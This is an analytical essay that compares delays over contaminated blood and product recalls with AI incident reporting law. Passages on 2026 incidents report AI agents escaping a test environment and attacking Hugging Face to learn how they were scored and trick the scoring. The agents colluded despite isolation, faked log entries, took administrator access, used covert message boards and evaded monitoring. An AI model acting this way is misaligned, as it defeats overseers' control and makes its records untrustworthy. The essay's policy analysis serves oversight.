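Galbraith attended the meeting, but the members did not have his letter, and Smith did not recall him mentioning it. The full committee endorsed the decision the following week with little or no discussion. Nobody told the responsible minister, Simon Glenarthur, and the sub-committee did not keep the question under active review.

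The inquiry concluded that, in retrospect, the decision was almost certainly wrong, and that stopping imports would have saved many lives. France seems to have managed a temporary halt. According to a Cutter memo of May 1983, it had stopped all imports while it considered offers of heat-treated concentrate.

British regulators could be strict when a product failed a clear requirement. In January 1981 the Committee on Safety of Medicines rejected an appeal by Speywood, which sold relabelled Cutter concentrate, because the company could not show where the plasma came from. The authorities then kept further batches off the market. But in the 1970s they had licensed the same concentrate under its original name, Koate, without receiving all the information they had requested about its donors. Officials had a simple reason to refuse Speywood, because its paperwork was missing, but to withdraw all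 American concentrate they would have had to reverse several of their own earlier decisions.

### How "no conclusive proof" became policy

Officials wrote in the background note to the Prime Minister's first briefing, in early May 1983, that there was no conclusive proof that blood transmitted AIDS but that the evidence suggested it probably did. The line they gave her to use in public mentioned the lack of conclusive proof but not the evidence that blood probably did transmit it.

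It happened again in July. Walford drafted a reply for Glenarthur to send to a member of the House of Lords, and wrote that there was no conclusive proof but "the assumption is that such transmission may be possible". Six days later another official sent the minister's office a version without that clause, and Glenarthur signed it. The Infected Blood Inquiry could not establish who had removed the clause or why.

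On 1 September the health minister Kenneth Clarke used the phrase when he announced a leaflet for blood donors. The leaflet's draft had asked whether blood and blood products could transmit AIDS and answered "Almost certainly yes". The government thus planned to warn donors more bluntly than it warned recipients. In October the trade union leader Clive Jenkins asked Glenarthur what he would consider conclusive evidence, given that nobody had identified the cause of AIDS. Glenarthur replied in January that the circumstantial evidence was strong but that there was still no conclusive evidence.

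The inquiry called the phrase technically correct but "indefensible". It thought officials had used it to reassure patients, and perhaps to excuse the department for not acting more boldly. The phrase may also have prolonged the delay, since a minister who withdrew American concentrate would have had to explain what had changed. The department dropped it by March 1984, with no recorded decision by ministers.

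### What the law requires of AI developers

Concentrate needed a licence before it could go on general sale, but the EU, California and New York require no licence to release an AI model, so their officials depend heavily on what developers report. The table lists the main duties as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
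| EU AI Act, article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Developers that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | None of its own | August 2025 |
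| EU AI Act, articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Set by each country | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
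| New York, RAISE Act | Developers defined much as in California | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must monitor those systems throughout their use (article 72) and report serious incidents (article 73). These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 will have little effect until those rules apply.

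The EU's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on the outcome. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's threshold is higher in most respects. Developers must report the theft of a model's files, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or injury. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law limits to dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Finally, they must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic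 risk. This last provision applies even if nobody was hurt, so it covers one narrow kind of near miss.

The United States has no general federal law on reporting AI incidents. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications and a false police tip, a White House task force demanded that AI companies disclose such incidents. Congress has set no deadline for complying and no fine for ignoring the demand, although Curi, Caputo and Fried's headline called it a mandate. The same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for dealing with AI incidents. Companies may still follow the demand and the practices, as plasma companies followed the FDA's informal letters, but the FDA could have suspended the plasma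 companies' licences if they had refused.

### Two incidents that tested the rules

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. California officials said that the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). Their position is understandable, because most of the categories in California's SB 53 do not cover a break-in that injures nobody.

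EU law is less clear. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that developers had to report the Hugging Face break-in but might not have to report future incidents. The break-in could count as serious harm to property, and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers serious cybersecurity breaches. A similar intrusion that did little damage would be harder to classify. It is also debatable how far duties written for models on the EU market extend to a model that a developer uses only internally.

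The dispute over RubyGems, an online library of software packages, shows how much incident reporting depends on the developer's own judgement. On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the library in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A week later, a European Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

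OpenAI may not have broken the law. If its account is correct, there may have been nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt would have been a near miss, which the Act's definition seems to exclude. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv suggested that the company might be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly and reporting only its most serious cases.

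The Commission has warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, but the warning does not define the threshold for reporting. Dennis Donohue's recall criteria of 1983 were similarly vague. The Commission could publish worked examples, including one of a failed break-in. It could also ask for a short report whenever outsiders make a credible allegation that the developer cannot rule out.

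California took another approach on 16 November and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the break-in foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit can punish a company for an incident it had no duty to report, but it is a poor substitute for a report. The state must first find out about the incident, and a company that expects to be sued has a reason to say as little as possible.

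### Should developers have to report more?

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, yet the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements.

Near misses are valuable because they can expose a fault before it causes harm. An AI agent that tries to break into a company and fails may reveal the same fault as one that succeeds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents because reports of them can reveal new risks and help to evaluate safeguards. But it notes that, as of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident.

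Without a tight definition of a near miss, regulators could receive far too many reports. Anthropic's wider search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If one in 10,000 of them had counted as a near miss, Anthropic alone would have owed 920 reports, and an important one could have gone unnoticed among them. Galbraith's letter reached only a few officials, even though their department was not overwhelmed with such warnings.

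A sensible rule would separate urgent reports from routine ones. Developers could promptly report near misses in which a model got out of its test environment, reached someone else's systems or disabled its monitoring. For less serious events, they could send regular totals with a few examples. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so it could add these totals to that requirement.

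A harder objection is that wider duties might discourage companies from looking for incidents. Reporting deadlines generally start when a developer discovers an incident, so a 15-day deadline would not have begun until Anthropic found its model's first visa application, more than four months after the event. A developer that searched less would have fewer incidents to report. Extending the law to near misses would strengthen this incentive, because most near misses leave no victim who could complain.

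One answer is to protect companies that report honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, recommends safe harbours that would shield developers from legal liability arising from their participation. It also suggests that companies joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit, refunded in stages if they take part in good faith. GovAI also wants to try out safe harbours. Stopping prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence would encourage candour, but excusing the underlying harm would leave Hugging Face or a patient with no remedy.

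The other option is to require developers to search for signs of harm. Article 72 of the EU AI Act will do this for high-risk systems, and lawmakers could set a minimum for the most capable models, such as regular checks of a random sample of agent activity. Inspectors could then ask how much a company had searched as well as what it had found. Small developers might struggle with the added costs, but these would be modest for companies that already run such searches.

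### Who can order a model withdrawn?

The European Commission has the clearest power. Under article 93 of the AI Act, it may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of turnover if they do not comply. Like the FDA's voluntary recalls, these requests are hard to refuse. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can therefore legally obtain the kind of analysis that the FDA lacked in July 1983, if it hires enough people.

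Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials the power to order a model off the market. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not include that ban. State prosecutors can still ask a court for an injunction under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has also required some companies to delete models as part of settlements. In 2021, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with improperly obtained pictures.

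Countries can also act through other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, on privacy grounds, to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, until OpenAI made changes and restored the service. Such laws allow a quick response, but only if the danger involves something they cover.

A withdrawal order would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. With a hosted model, most of the delay would come from officials deciding whether to issue the order. In July 1983 British officials rejected withdrawal partly because they thought there was too little cryoprecipitate, and apparently nobody had asked each transfusion centre how much it could make. AI regulators could find out now which hospitals and public services depend on a particular model and how quickly they could switch to another.

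## Tracing those exposed and investigating what went wrong

Withdrawing a product protects only the people who have not used it yet. When American blood banks began testing donations for HIV in 1985, thousands of people had already caught it from a transfusion and did not know. They would typically feel well for about five years, so until somebody told them, they had no reason to take precautions. But from the start they could infect a partner, and they might conceive a child or give blood.

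Lookback was the main way to find people who had been exposed. If a regular donor tested positive, a blood centre could search its files for the donor's earlier donations and ask hospitals which patients had received them. The hospital then informed a doctor, who was supposed to tell the patient. Staff could also start from a patient with AIDS and work back to the donors. Both methods required records at every step and a doctor willing to tell patients. Patricia Hewitt, a British transfusion specialist, told the Infected Blood Inquiry that centres sometimes wrote to five or six doctors about one patient without any of them taking responsibility.

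### Slow starts in the United States and Canada

In July 1985 the FDA told blood banks that when a repeat donor tested positive, they should trace the donor's earlier donations and notify whoever had received the products, so that hospitals could destroy any that remained. But the FDA made no recommendations about telling patients. In 1988 a presidential directive instructed the health department to develop a policy for tracing recipients and warning them. The FDA showed its advisers a draft in January 1991, and they approved the final version that September. The Institute of Medicine called the earlier lack of a policy "peculiar" and found no sign that a shortage of money was to blame, since local blood centres would have done most of the work.

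The 1991 recommendations were for blood centres to search for anyone who had received the donor's blood in the previous five years. For a donor who first tested positive in September 1991, the search went back only to September 1986, when blood banks had been testing for well over a year. The recipients in most danger had received untested blood before the spring of 1985. If the FDA had adopted the same five-year rule in 1985, it would have covered most of them.

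Some American patients did not have to wait for the FDA. Horace Krever's *Final Report* for the Commission of Inquiry on the Blood System in Canada says that lookbacks were well under way throughout the United States in 1986. Canada had no national policy until the autumn of 1987, and by the following summer the Red Cross had completed only about 20 per cent of its documented cases. The Red Cross had never dealt with recipients before and could not force hospitals to keep proper records.

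Krever thought the need to tell people had been obvious since the summer of 1984. Yet in July 1985 Canada's Bureau of Biologics called notification a matter of "ethics" and left it to professional societies. Krever concluded that government officials appeared to care more about "deflecting controversy" than about informing people who might have HIV, though he was inferring their motives. Poor records and donors who had moved explain some of the delay. But even when officials could not trace individuals, they could have used the press and television to urge people who had received transfusions to get tested. They made few such efforts until the early 1990s.

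### Britain's two lookbacks

Britain began its HIV lookback on 14 October 1985, the day it began testing donations. The Infected Blood Inquiry judged that the lookback worked reasonably well and prevented a number of infections. One weakness was that it could miss donors who had already stopped giving blood. Transfusion centres had persuaded many donors at high risk to stop, so these donors never took the new test and nobody knew whether to trace their earlier donations. Doctors could have found some of them by asking every HIV patient about past donations. Two specialists raised this three times with a government advisory group between October 1985 and January 1986, but the Chief Medical Officer did not write to doctors about it until April.

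Tracing went much worse for hepatitis C. Britain began testing donations for it in September 1991 but did not start a national lookback until April 1995. The inquiry puts the gap at four and a half years, although its own dates give about three and a half. Two advisory committees had passed the question back and forth. In January 1991 one recognised an ethical duty to tell recipients, and a month later the other recommended against a lookback.

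Officials objected to the cost and effort of tracing patients. They also argued that the news would only distress people, because doctors had no effective treatment. Doctors had no effective treatment for HIV in 1985 either, yet Britain had traced those patients. People who knew they had hepatitis could at least drink less alcohol and avoid sharing a toothbrush. The inquiry thought that embarrassment and fear of lawsuits had also discouraged officials.

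Jack Gillon, a transfusion consultant in Edinburgh, considered the position "entirely unacceptable" and started his own lookback in September 1991. He won support for it by calling it a pilot study. In the first six months, 15 of the 20 infected donors were regular donors, and all the recipients he identified had hepatitis C. His results appeared in December 1994.

Scotland's blood service had wanted to begin a full lookback that June, but the Department of Health in London insisted on a single British programme, partly because an early start in one region might help patients elsewhere to sue. In December, the department's lawyers advised that the health secretary might have a legal duty to trace recipients. This advice helped persuade ministers, who agreed to a lookback within weeks.

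By then some of the records needed to trace patients no longer existed. Hospital laboratories generally kept transfusion records for 10 to 12 years, so with each year of delay, another year's patients could no longer be traced. According to Hewitt, between 1991 and 1995 laboratories destroyed their records from the early 1980s. She thought the lookback missed only a small number of surviving patients as a result, because about half of all blood components go to people who die of their illness within a year.

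The programme also gave false reassurance. It covered only donors who had returned to give blood after testing began, but official information suggested that it would find everyone. Margaret Donnelly, who had received a transfusion in October 1990, asked her doctor about it. He assumed she was clear because nobody had contacted him, and she did not learn that she had hepatitis C until 2005. Ten years later, officials estimated that about 2,200 people in England still had hepatitis C from blood or blood products without knowing. Ministers decided to remind family doctors to offer tests, and rejected contacting everyone who had received a transfusion before 1991.

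Notification can also do harm. In 2004 British haemophilia centres told patients that plasma products might have exposed them to variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, and about 4,000 people learned that they were at risk. When the Infected Blood Inquiry reported, only one person with haemophilia was thought to have caught the infection this way, and he had died of something else. Yet people who received such warnings have had more difficulty getting medical treatment, because they must declare the risk beforehand. This was a stronger reason to make sure that hospitals and dentists would still treat them than to avoid warning them, since people who knew of the risk could avoid passing the disease on through surgery or donated blood.

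### Missing files and a late inquiry

The Infected Blood Inquiry identified three sets of British government papers that had been lost or destroyed:

- files relevant to the lawsuit that people with haemophilia and HIV brought against the government;
- papers of the committee that had recommended against the hepatitis C lookback, particularly from 1989 to 1991;
- the private office papers of David Owen, a health minister in the mid-1970s. A note in his files recorded their destruction as "Normal procedure after 10 years".

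Under 1971 guidance, departments were to keep important files for a second review after 25 years. Papers from the 1970s about Britain's failure to make enough of its own concentrate should therefore still have existed when the lawsuit began in 1989. Many could not be found, although they concerned one of the patients' main complaints. The department destroyed one volume of the committee's files in September 1994, before its review date, and the remaining volumes in 1997 and 1998.

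Planet Radio's *Catalogue of failures, calamity, cover-up* lists "the deliberate destruction of some documents" among the inquiry's findings. Other losses may have been routine. Paper files took up space, and guidance from 1994 allowed a fairly junior official to have a file destroyed two years after its last document if the file had no further administrative value. A routine like this destroys evidence unless somebody suspends it as soon as a serious problem emerges.

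Malhotra's *The Infected Blood Inquiry Report* recounts that the Prime Minister, Theresa May, announced the inquiry in July 2017. This was 35 years after the CDC's first report on haemophilia and AIDS. Langstaff acknowledged that the inquiry's answers could not be as complete as they might have been 30 years earlier. He also concluded that the government's refusal to give answers had added to the suffering of survivors and families, many of whom died before he reported.

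Canada investigated much sooner, but legal challenges led by the Red Cross delayed Krever's final report, according to *Krever Report Released* (Maclean's, 1997). The delay mattered less than it might have, because he had published an interim report in February 1995 and governments had already adopted many of his recommendations.

### How late the money came

In 1997, the American makers of concentrate agreed to settle with more than 6,000 people with haemophilia who had contracted HIV. Reported totals range from $600 million to $660 million, or about $100,000 for each claimant. "Blood shield" laws had been an obstacle for claimants because they protected suppliers of some blood products from liability unless the suppliers had been negligent.

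The settlement came 15 years after the first warning. If a company discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, a payment of $100,000 due in 15 years is worth

100,000 ÷ 1.1¹⁵ ≈ $24,000

If the company also thinks it has only a 50% chance of having to pay, the figure falls to $12,000. The managers who decide have even less reason to worry, because most will have left their jobs before the damages are due. Damages paid so late are therefore a weak incentive to pay for precautions against a slow disease.

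In Britain taxpayers are paying most of the cost. In October 2024 the government set aside £11.8 billion for a compensation scheme that also covers transfusion patients and relatives, so the sum is not comparable with the American settlement. The following year Langstaff criticised delays that had left victims "harmed further" (Dunn, *Infected blood scandal delays leave dying patients 'in limbo'*). Canadian provinces agreed to pay people infected with HIV through blood $30,000 a year for life. According to Maclean's, they excluded relatives whom those patients had infected. An earlier lookback might have protected some of those relatives.

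### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI faced an investigation within weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. No customer was using the models under test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, is now public.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the break-in. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert on the 19th led staff to discover that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and the company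 publicly accepted responsibility on the 21st. It later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The damage was tiny compared with that caused by contaminated blood. But OpenAI's monitoring had failed to detect hundreds of agents attacking another company, and a similar attack on a hospital could have been far more serious.

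### What METR could examine

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

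They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

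OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions. METR did not examine the agents' misbehaviour in May, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards or its plans to improve them. METR could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted.

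The evidence also had gaps. METR estimated that it had records of slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered much, but could not rule it out.

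Three people could not read so much material, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but was not confident it would have detected any. Langstaff's witnesses had poor memories and sometimes reputations to protect, but he did not have to rely on any of them to summarise the documents.

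METR also acknowledged a conflict of interest. It relies on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. This influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although it stood by its conclusions. The investigation was still valuable because outsiders saw raw evidence while it was fresh and published the limits of their work. But METR was studying why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and its remit did not include the blood inquiries' central question of what people inside the organisation knew and why they did not act sooner.

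### What a developer needs to keep

An investigator of an AI incident needs several kinds of record. The comparisons with blood in the table are inferences.

| Record | What it is for | Counterpart in the blood cases | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which account used which model version, and when | Finding the people exposed | Batch numbers and transfusion records | Contains some personal data, but no conversations |
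| Conversations, and logs of agents' actions | Establishing what the model did | Patients' medical notes | Users' privacy; agents may tamper with logs |
| The model version itself | Repeating the behaviour and testing explanations | Stanford's stored samples of donated blood | Somebody might steal a dangerous model |
| Memos, messages and minutes | Learning who knew what, and why they waited | The memos of Steven Ojala at Cutter | Staff may avoid writing things down |

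Logs from internal tests usually contain little about the public, so privacy is rarely a good reason to delete them. A developer should store the logs where the agents being tested cannot access them. It should also keep old model versions in a form that approved investigators can run.

Keeping users' conversations is harder, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. In May 2025 an American court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI would normally have erased them within 30 days, and it objected that the order undermined its privacy promises. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September.

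Erasing deleted chats after 30 days protects privacy but would leave little evidence of a harm that took two years to appear. Keeping everything for decades would tempt thieves and governments. A reasonable compromise is to keep the first record in the table for many years, since a lookback requires only a record of who was exposed. The developer could delete most conversations on schedule but stop deleting the relevant ones as soon as it received a credible signal. It would still have lost the conversations it deleted before the signal, so it might ask some users for permission to keep theirs longer for safety research.

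### Telling the people affected

OpenAI says it has notified the organisations affected by its agents. However, Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion for itself, and Australian officials heard about the Medicare breach a month after OpenAI found it.

Developers have less practice in warning individual users. Laws in Europe and in every American state require companies to tell people about certain leaks of personal data, but these laws do not cover dangerous advice from a chatbot. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI published explanations but apparently did not contact the people the model had encouraged to act rashly.

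The lab could have shown a notice to every account that had used the faulty version, without reading any conversations. The fault would not have harmed most recipients, and some might have worried needlessly. Searching for the riskiest conversations would have allowed more specific warnings, but it would have intruded more on users' privacy. For a mild fault, a general notice is probably enough. If a model had given wrong doses for a medicine, the case for a search would be much stronger.

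### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Families have sued OpenAI over deaths they link to ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to delusions or violent crimes, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

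Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they had released a product they knew could harm consumers. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that these states allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policy.

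California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack also covers other incidents during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. OpenAI has described its published cases as examples, so the gap alone does not prove deception.

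An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and had cooperated with the attorney general. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, and alleges that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

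The civil penalties could be small. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, which would come to $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. If the court instead counted every person OpenAI misled, the total would be far higher. The state also wants the profits from the alleged violations and orders to change how OpenAI works, which may matter more to the company than the penalties.

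California sued only four months after the break-in, so an AI developer can face a liability claim quickly when the harm is sudden and the victim notices it. The lawsuit may also produce evidence that METR did not examine, because the state can demand internal messages about what staff knew before July. OpenAI has had a clear reason to preserve those messages since at least 30 September, when the state served it with a subpoena.

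## Whether recalls in other industries show the same pattern

Governments investigated contaminated blood because thousands of people had died. A company that heeds a warning and harms hardly anyone does not face a public inquiry, so a reader who knows only Cutter and Armour may overestimate how often firms delay. Researchers have tried to measure how firms usually behave by studying hundreds or thousands of recalls and withdrawals of drugs, cars and medical devices.

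### How long dangerous drugs stay on sale

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, identified 95 prescription drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn since 1950 at least partly because of deaths. For each drug, they compared the date of the first reported death with the date of the first withdrawal in any country. Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 31 were first withdrawn within a year of that report, 12 in the second year and 38 (47 per cent) later. Doctors reported deaths sooner after launch for newer drugs, but the wait between report and withdrawal did not consistently shorten in 60 years.

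In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), the same researchers widened the search to all harmful reactions. Half of the drugs stayed on sale for six years or more after the first report. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, but this is probably too low, because a recent drug can appear in the data only if it has already been withdrawn. Early estimates of how long AIDS took to develop were too short for the same reason. Authorities withdrew 39 per cent of the drugs in only one country each, and withdrawals were rarest in Africa. Protection was similarly uneven between countries when Cutter exported unheated concentrate.

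These figures show that long waits are common, but some of those waits may have been justified. People who take medicines also die of other causes, and a single ambiguous death may not justify a withdrawal. The longest delay in the 2015 study was 56 years, for phenobarbital, which doctors in many countries still prescribe for epilepsy. Onakpoya and his colleagues also had no data on warnings or restrictions that came before a withdrawal, and their dates do not show whether the company or the regulator was slow to act.

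### What predicts delay in cars and medical devices

American medical device makers mostly decide on recalls themselves. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) reports that all 3,934 device recalls between 2020 and 2024 were voluntary. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the FDA has had the power to order device recalls since 1990 and has used it four times.

*The decision to recall* (Ball, Shah and Donohue, 2018) reports a randomised experiment with 167 managers at a large device company. Managers were less likely to recall a product if they did not understand the root cause of its defect, or if a doctor could spot the defect before using the device. Shah told Medical Xpress (2018) that most of these managers are technically minded and want to know why a product failed before they take a costly step, although the FDA doesn't require them to know the cause. Managers who were more inclined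 to reflect before answering issued fewer recalls, apparently because they looked for more information first.

The experiment was randomised, so it is better evidence of cause than a study of past recalls. But it took place at one company, and nobody's job or health depended on the answers. The finding about doctors is consistent with the evidence on contaminated blood, since Duncan Thomas recommended Hyland's British licence believing that doctors could weigh the hazard.

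The severity of a defect alone seems to be a poor guide to how a company will respond. In *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (2017), Meike Eilert and colleagues found that American carmakers took longer to issue a recall when the problem was more severe, though less so for brands with a reputation for reliability. They counted from the day the regulator opened an investigation, so they missed any earlier delay. The researcher Ujjal Mukherjee told Medical Xpress that device makers were more likely to give an "ultracautious" response when there were reports of severe harm. The two results are hard to compare, because one concerns speed and the other whether a firm did more than the evidence required.

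Competitors' actions also seem to affect when firms recall products. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, analysed 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013 with a statistical model in which each recall can temporarily make another more likely. They found that 73 per cent came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, and the first recall led to an average of 7.6 more. The stock market loss was up to 67 per cent larger for the first company than for those that followed. A carmaker that knows of a defect therefore has a reason to wait until another firm issues a recall first, much as Armour would have tested its plasma only if a competitor was gaining from doing so.

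Nobody could observe the waiting, which weakens this evidence. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) notes that the car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, does not make firms state when they learned of a defect. Clusters could also form because carmakers buy parts from the same supplier, or because one firm's recall makes others check their own complaints. In the last case, a cluster would suggest that recalls were coming sooner than they otherwise would.

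The FDA does require that date for devices, so researchers can measure the delay directly. In *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, Jessica Darby and colleagues studied 2,144 recalls by 50 listed device companies between 2002 and 2015. Companies whose chief executives owned more of the stock were slower to recall products, especially those with the most serious defects. A 2 per cent increase in the chief executive's share was associated with a delay of 26 days, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?* reports a study in which a 10 per cent increase in female directors was associated with a 16-day faster response to the most dangerous defects. Both results are correlations, and companies whose chief executives own more stock or whose boards include few women may differ in other ways that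 slow them down.

### Does delay pay?

Darby and her colleagues also found that waiting an extra three weeks nearly doubled the fall in a company's share price, mostly for severe defects. Mukherjee, who worked on the study, concluded that "the waiting game doesn't ultimately work". The data don't support so broad a conclusion, because they include only companies that eventually recalled a product and leave out any firm that kept quiet about a defect nobody else noticed.

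Suppose a prompt recall costs shareholders 1 unit, a late one costs 2, and a firm that waits has a probability *q* of having to recall the product later. Waiting then costs 2*q* on average, which is less than 1 if *q* is below one half. Lawsuits would make late recalls more expensive and lower that threshold. But a company that expects a defect to stay hidden can still gain by waiting, while its customers bear the risk.

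*Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) notes that earlier work on regulators' investigations has the same gap, because nearly all of it covers investigations that ended in a recall. The paper provides data on 628 investigations that the car regulator opened between 2009 and 2021, including those that led to no recall. The data should help, but they leave out defects that never reached the regulator.

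*Before It’s Too Late* uses a mathematical model to study how hard a profit-maximising manufacturer investigates a defect, and reports supporting evidence from the car industry. In the model, a firm is more likely to consider delay if it notices the defect early in the product's life, if publicity would hurt sales badly, or if its profit margin is large compared with the cost of a recall. A firm that considers delay also investigates less, and less still if the defect is more likely to require a recall. If this is right, companies partly choose not to know about their products' dangers.

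### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) shows how doubt about the cause of a harm can prolong a firm's delay in acting on it. The FDA approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999. In 2000, Merck's VIGOR trial compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 0.4 per cent of them had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen.

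*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains that the trial could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, because no patient took a placebo. The researchers who ran the trial suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin prevents. Chance could account for some of the difference, since there were only about 20 heart attacks in all.

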